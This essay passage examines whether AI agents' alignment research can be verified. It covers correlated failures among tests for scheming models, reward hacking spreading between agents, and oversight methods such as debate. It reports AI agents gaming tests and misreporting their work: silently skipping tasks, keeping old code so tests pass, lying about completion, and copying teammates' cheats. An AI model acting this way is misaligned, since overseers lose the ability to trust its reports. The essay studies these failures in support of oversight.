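People are unreliable judges of such questions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, without evidence that it existed. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, also at the Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that they could make alignment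 research harder to automate than capabilities research.

The premise about feedback is weaker for current systems. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Their argument applies fully only to systems so capable that one undetected failure could be catastrophic.

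### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

Human research also contains undetected errors, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to expect worse from agents. They give five, beginning with optimisation pressure: training rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain. Reviewers of the next batch find only

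10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18

errors where they used to find 100. The work looks far better, yet the number of errors that slip past them has fallen only from 100 to 82. (The numbers are invented.)

Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test work out that it is being tested. A reviewer could just as easily overlook Claude's memory of published circuits, which Haklay and colleagues exposed by questioning the model without tools. But the strangeness of such mistakes can also help a reviewer, because once somebody has noticed an odd habit in a model, a simple program can search every study for it.

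Copies of one model share weights and training data, so a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the research agent. Pfau thinks science is trustworthy mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field would lose this if one model did all the research. A larger volume of research is also harder to check, because reviewers who have to read quickly catch less and there are more hidden connections between results. If an agent invents the metric, any flaw in the metric affects every later study that optimises it.

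The remaining reason, which is speculative, is that solving alignment for superhuman systems may take arguments that people can't follow at all. So far, people can follow the agents' arguments. Wen and colleagues describe one of their agents' methods, overlap density, as alien, but its main idea is simple. It favours training examples whose labels fit the way the student model already groups similar texts, and trains on the best half. The researchers do expect that agents optimising only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

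### Ten tests that share one flaw

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Together the papers look reassuring, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so they may all be wrong if the theory is wrong.

Say that each of ten tests misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten miss it with probability

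0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

Now let half of that 10% come from a single fault that all the tests share. There is a 5% chance that the fault is present and every test misses. Otherwise each test misses with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that all ten miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

Each test is as good as before, but a complete failure is 500 million times more likely. The table shows how this changes a safety assessment that starts from a 20% chance that the model is scheming and assumes that a harmless model always passes.

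| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if misses are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

When the tests share a fault, the last eight add almost nothing. A single test that does not depend on their common assumption would be more useful than all of them.

A reader commenting on a summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on LessWrong compared this with the pricing of structured credit before 2008. Analysts had used a period in which house prices only rose to estimate how defaults were correlated. Their models fitted that period well and failed together when it ended.

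Comparing studies two at a time can also miss dependencies. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and study C is wrong exactly when A and B are both wrong or both right. Every pair looks independent, which suggests a 1/8 chance that all three are wrong, but the true chance is 1/4.

Safety engineers already have a tool for combining evidence, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But its builders can include only the dependencies they know about. An agent could instead select a few key papers, which would make the evidence simpler to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection.

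### How agents report unfinished work

Current agents often mislead people, though the argument doesn't depend on this. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. In another task, it had to convert a program so that its functions could run concurrently and accept interruptions. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its report called this an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

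Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. On some sets of very hard tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded work that merely looked successful to its graders, and does not see the cheating as deliberate sabotage.

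These are one researcher's impressions, from tasks chosen to push the models to their limits with little supervision. But an AI company employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* did not dispute its specific claims, even though they sometimes call current models pretty aligned. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the companies' own figures from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. Such tasks are an extreme case, because an honest agent can only report failure.

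Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like the ones in the post. But Greenblatt thought they would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer, which are the tasks a safety assessment depends on.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 with 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to give the tests special treatment, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

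| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, judged by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so only the large differences between them matter. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Catching a cheat was therefore not enough to prevent copying while the cheat remained visible. Other agents can learn a working method from a cheat, and they also seem to treat an acceptance label as permission. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added one line to tell agents that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

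The effect of an honest teammate's warning depended on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

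So in safety research, five agents that share a forum do not provide five independent replications. Shared work doesn't always lead to mass cheating, though. The agents run by Chen and colleagues also shared a forum and their code, but monitors rarely caught them cheating, perhaps partly because a monitor had to approve the code before each run. Cheating also depends on the model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another study had found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

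Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had not. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting new sessions may stop much of the spread.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

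Wen and colleagues have a strong reply to these concerns. They found their agents' methods much quicker to check than to invent. The agents usually removed components that made no difference, and the methods' complexity rose at first, then levelled off while the scores kept improving. The agents also left a record of every failed attempt, which human researchers seldom publish. If checking is this quick, one person can supervise many agents, and the scarce skill becomes designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

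Carlsmith offers a broader reason for optimism. Much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If the finished method works on new data and new models, a reviewer does not have to approve of every decision the agent made.

Chen and colleagues accept part of the worry, so they picked failures with public benchmarks, where fixed tests rather than a reviewer's opinion would decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Choosing the benchmarks still takes judgement, which can be wrong. The deception fix, for example, did much worse in audits than on its benchmarks.

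Saving time also doesn't guarantee that people find the errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw coding agents whose programs contained planted defects. Some of the defects passed the automatic checks. One program, for instance, merged two classes in a timetable if the first ended just as the second began. Depending on the task, people caught between 8% and 75% of such defects, but their average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5, so they evidently could not tell which of their checks had worked.

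AI checkers have a related weakness even in mathematics, where answers are usually clear-cut. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but somebody has to check that the formal version states what the original text meant. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested models on that comparison. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whole items had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items. The model would therefore look reliable if judged by its overall verdicts, but anyone who used it to repair the defects would leave many in place. When the researchers removed context needed to decide, it usually made its own assumption and gave a verdict anyway.

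Wen and colleagues' experience is therefore good evidence about whether a method raises a trustworthy score, since they did much of their checking with the score. We can learn little from it about whether the score measures the right thing, which is the judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

One LessWrong commenter accepts that agents will produce many hidden errors but expects a different result. People will know that AI-made research is unreliable and discount it, so the main cost will be lost productivity and not false confidence. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. A standard formula shows how easily this could happen. If n papers estimate the same quantity equally well, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth as much as

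n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent papers. With a correlation of only 0.001, a million papers are worth about a thousand. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth ten. Readers who discount for the smaller correlation when the larger one is true will still be much too confident. The commenter's reply works only if people can estimate how strongly the errors are correlated, which is one of the judgements in dispute.

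### Training on easier tasks

Human approval is an unreliable reward for tasks that are hard to supervise. One of two alternatives that Bowkis and colleagues consider is to train agents on a related task that people can score, and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new designs.

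Some researchers expect that training models on a growing range of checkable tasks will give them good judgement in general, and models have already become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will do well on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

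Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training could make up for the lack of a test, but their best method worked only half as well on code as on mathematics. They knew this only because they had the correct answers. On a research question without known answers, nobody could tell how well the method had worked. Methods that compare the weak teacher's label with the strong student's own prediction also can't correct a mistake that both models make.

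### Dividing up the judgement

The other approach, scalable oversight, tries to improve the feedback itself, often by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, one model defends a claim and another attacks it until the dispute narrows to a single step that a person can assess. This works best when the claim rests on a chain of deductions, because one bad step is enough to reject the claim. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Someone still has to judge how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to a real one, and existing debate methods have no good way to combine such judgements when their errors are correlated.

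Early experiments on debate are promising but don't address that problem. Pfau compared two uses of extra critiques when a judge scores a proposed solution. Averaging over many critiques helped a great deal, but selecting the most damaging one made little difference except in one programming setting. The debate-like methods also beat simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points. However, averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. In another research update from 2026, Pfau reports that training on debate games made models' proposals more accurate but led to judge hacking.

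Some of the judgement may be easier to supervise than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. A commenter who verifies robots and other physical AI systems points out that engineers can measure which situations a test programme has covered and search systematically for those it has missed. This would turn part of one large judgement into many ordinary checks. The commenter acknowledges that the method would not help researchers combine correlated evidence or decide whether a proxy is relevant to alignment, and that it would work poorly on a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

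Another reader has been building an interface to make agents' research easier to review, with one-click replication and a display of assumptions that several studies share. So far it has not been useful enough to replace the reader's normal way of working. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could then check carefully. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies. But if the original papers all made the same mistake, an accurate condensation would reproduce it.

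All of these methods need to be tested on questions that have known answers but are hard for the people supervising. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and research projects completed after a model's training data ends. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are close to the second kind of test, but such tests accumulate slowly because each one needs an unpublished human study for comparison.
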